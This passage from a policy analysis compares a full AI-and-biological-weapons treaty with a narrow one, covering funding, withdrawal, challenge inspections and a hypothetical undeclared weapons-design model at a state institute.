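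A technical body is straightforward to set up but may be harder to keep running. The OPCW has 193 member states and an annual budget of €83 million, according to HeadTopics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因*. Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November that a quarter of this was unpaid. Three days earlier, she had written to staff that the largest contributor, the United States, had not yet paid its full share for 2026. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that she asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December. The State Department would not comment on the payment but said it valued the OPCW's work.

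MIRI's version would be even more vulnerable to missed payments, because only members of its Executive Council would fund the regular budget. If the United States and China were still the only members and split the cost evenly, either could halve the budget by not paying.

The OPCW has roughly 500 staff and costs about €166,000 a year per post, including travel, laboratories and buildings. If a combined treaty needed 500 staff for laboratories and 500 for data centres, it would cost about €166 million a year at that rate. The IAEA spends very roughly €160 million a year on nuclear verification. These figures leave out what companies and governments would spend preparing for inspections.

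The inspectorate's annual budget would be small by the standards of the AI industry. At the price in the draft, the 29,000 H100s needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would cost about $900 million, several times as much. Governments could easily afford the inspections, but the OPCW's funding trouble shows that they may not pay for them.

### Starting and leaving

Miotti's treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states had ratified it, so it could start quickly but might begin with two countries that have no large data centres. The book's draft has no article on entry into force. A combined treaty would need a separate condition for each half, so that a delay over AI did not hold up the biological rules. The biological rules might start after 50 ratifications, and the AI rules only after the United States, China and the main chip-making countries had ratified.

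The two halves would also need different durations. Finke recommends that AI limits last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. A time limit is reasonable for restrictions that might become unnecessary, but it would not suit the ban on biological weapons. Finke also warns that developers who expected the limits to end could prepare for a burst of training.

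Withdrawal clauses in arms treaties tend to resemble the BWC's, but their notice periods differ. The BWC and the NPT both require three months (Finke mistakenly gives six for the NPT). The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve, and a state at war remains bound until the war ends.

Finke bases the four months for AI on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a party could leave in time to stay ahead. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

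The If Anyone Builds It draft instead uses the twelve months to ensure that the departing state cannot train a dangerous model afterwards. The state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government leaving to build more powerful AI would have little reason to comply. Finke's shorter period is more realistic, but it gives the remaining parties less time to respond.

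A longer notice period would be less useful in biology because bacteria grow quickly, so it matters more there that inspections continue until the last day. Drafters should also specify what happens when a country cancels its withdrawal notice. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the old notice and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. Many governments still do not accept that it left legally.

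A short separate-exit clause could let a party leave either half of the treaty without leaving the other, and bar any party from suspending the biological rules because of a breach of the AI rules. This would protect the biological ban very well. But a state that joined both halves could then drop only the AI limits, so the combined treaty would in practice work as two separate treaties.

### A full treaty and a narrow one

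A full treaty might have common articles on the technical body, secrecy, disputes and withdrawal, with one annex on advanced AI and another on biological weapons. Each state would accept both annexes when it joined, and could later withdraw from one of them.

A narrow treaty would cover only AI-assisted biological weapons. Parties would promise not to use AI in their own biological weapons programmes or supply models to anyone else's biological weapons programme. They would also enforce rules on model testing, the release of dangerous models and DNA screening. A small technical body would maintain the tests, compare national results and help governments investigate misuse by private groups.

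| | Full treaty | Narrow treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Parties needed | Nearly every state for biology; the United States, China and chip-making countries for AI | Countries with leading AI developers or DNA suppliers, then as many others as possible |
| Main checks | Declarations, laboratory visits, chip tracking, data-centre monitoring and inspections on suspicion | Model tests, audits of developers' safeguards and checks on DNA suppliers |
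| Rough yearly cost of the international body | €166 million for 1,000 staff | €17 million for 100 staff |
| Likely gaps | Small hidden laboratories, small biological models and copied models | State weapons programmes, natural strains and models already published |

The staff numbers are guesses for comparison, and the costs are based on the OPCW's average. Even the narrow body would be far larger than the BWC's support unit. The joint promise by three presidents that Lewis considered would need no staff, but nobody would check whether they kept it.

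### A suspected institute

Suppose a former employee tells a foreign embassy that a state institute, officially a vaccine centre, has trained a biological design model for weapons work and never declared it. Assume also that the country has joined whichever treaty is in force, and that the full version uses the inspection rules from the If Anyone Builds It draft.

Monitoring probably would not have caught the institute under either treaty. The draft lets an owner keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed earlier for these chips, 16 of them could do about 5.5 × 10²² operations in 100 days, more than five times the threshold for reporting a run. The institute could therefore break the reporting rule with too few chips to require monitoring. Both treaties would depend on the informant, and the draft sensibly requires parties to offer asylum to informants and their families.

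The government that received the tip would then ask the accused country for an explanation. Under the draft, that country must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days. The country would probably say that the model helps researchers design vaccines against agents an enemy might use. That could be true, and the BWC permits protective work. A narrow treaty could copy these deadlines, so the two versions would work equally well at this stage.

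The narrow treaty falls short on inspection because its technical body could audit a company's safeguards but could not enter a state institute without an invitation. Under the BWC, the accusing government could complain to the Security Council, but a permanent member might veto an investigation. The government could also publish its evidence, if it was willing to put the informant at risk.

Under the full treaty, the accuser could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. A majority of the council would have to approve it. In MIRI's version, the council approves such inspections and acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of itself. The CWC has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Yet no party to the CWC appears ever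 to have requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because a mistaken accuser would be embarrassed and might face a request in return.

If the council agreed, the country would have 24 hours to open the institute. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, but the staff could erase the model or send it elsewhere over a network. Inspectors might still find the chips, invoices, electricity records and training data, and they could interview the researchers.

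With that evidence, the inspectors could probably establish that the institute had trained a model it should have reported, but they would have much more trouble showing that the model was for weapons. A joint team would be useful because virologists could judge whether the training data suited a vaccine project while engineers reconstructed the training run. But if the records were consistent with protective research, the inspectors could report only a breach of the AI annex, and the more important accusation would remain unresolved even under the full treaty.

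If the inspectors did find written orders for a weapons programme, the council could demand further monitoring, require the country to give up its chips, or call for sanctions. This might work against a small country. The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 over its use of chemical weapons, but there is little sign that the penalty changed Bashar al-Assad's behaviour, because Syria began to cooperate seriously only after his government fell. The suspension was easy to reverse, and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office has since welcomed the restoration of Syria's rights and the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026.

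The full treaty would stall again if it were used against a great power. In November 2026, Britain said the OPCW's secretariat had confirmed that the methods in Ukraine's report that month on Russian riot-control agents met the secretariat's standards. Yet Britain was still asking other members to support an OPCW inquiry into who was responsible. Even a strong finding would not force a country like Russia to close the institute.

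The book's draft goes further and authorises "Protective Actions", which may include cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort. It justifies them as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and most lawyers would not regard training a model as one. States cannot override this limit by treaty, because the Charter prevails over other agreements. The draft also applies to countries that never joined and so have not consented to such strikes.

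A strike on the invented institute would also be dangerous in practice. Lewis recalls in his CEPA article that the United States mistakenly bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan based on satellite pictures and soil samples. He says the United States suspected biological weapons, although American officials in 1998 pointed to an ingredient of nerve gas. A strike on the institute could repeat that mistake or, if the accusation was correct, release whatever the laboratory was growing. An enforcement clause written for data centres should therefore not apply to laboratories that hold pathogens.

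### Steps that could come first

MIRI's paper recommends starting with confidence-building and transparency, much of which needs no treaty. The nearest opportunity is the BWC working group's last session. NTI reports that in August delegates made measurable progress on the proposed science body, including on when it would report and how it would compile findings for review conferences. The 2027 conference could create that body without amending the convention.

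Governments and companies can also begin testing each other's claims. SecureBio, an American biosecurity group, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. SecureBio calls this the first external review of its kind. American and Chinese institutes could compare their methods for such reviews while keeping the most dangerous questions secret. This would show whether they can agree on what counts as a failed test, which a narrow treaty would need to settle anyway.

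The same digest describes a new American policy on high-risk biological research. Under this policy, federal agencies assess a project's possible consequences before funding it, whereas older rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. Other governments could adopt similar rules and require all their DNA suppliers to screen orders. They could also rehearse shutting down a dangerous model, as Miotti suggests. A rehearsal would show whether officials knew whom to call at each company and had the legal power to order a shutdown.

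Washington and Beijing could agree that AI-assisted work on a pathogen counts as an incident for their new channel. Each could keep a national register of large chip clusters, which would help with export controls now and inspections later. The United States could pay what it owes the OPCW, since other governments will hesitate to fund a new inspectorate while an existing one is suspending work for lack of money.
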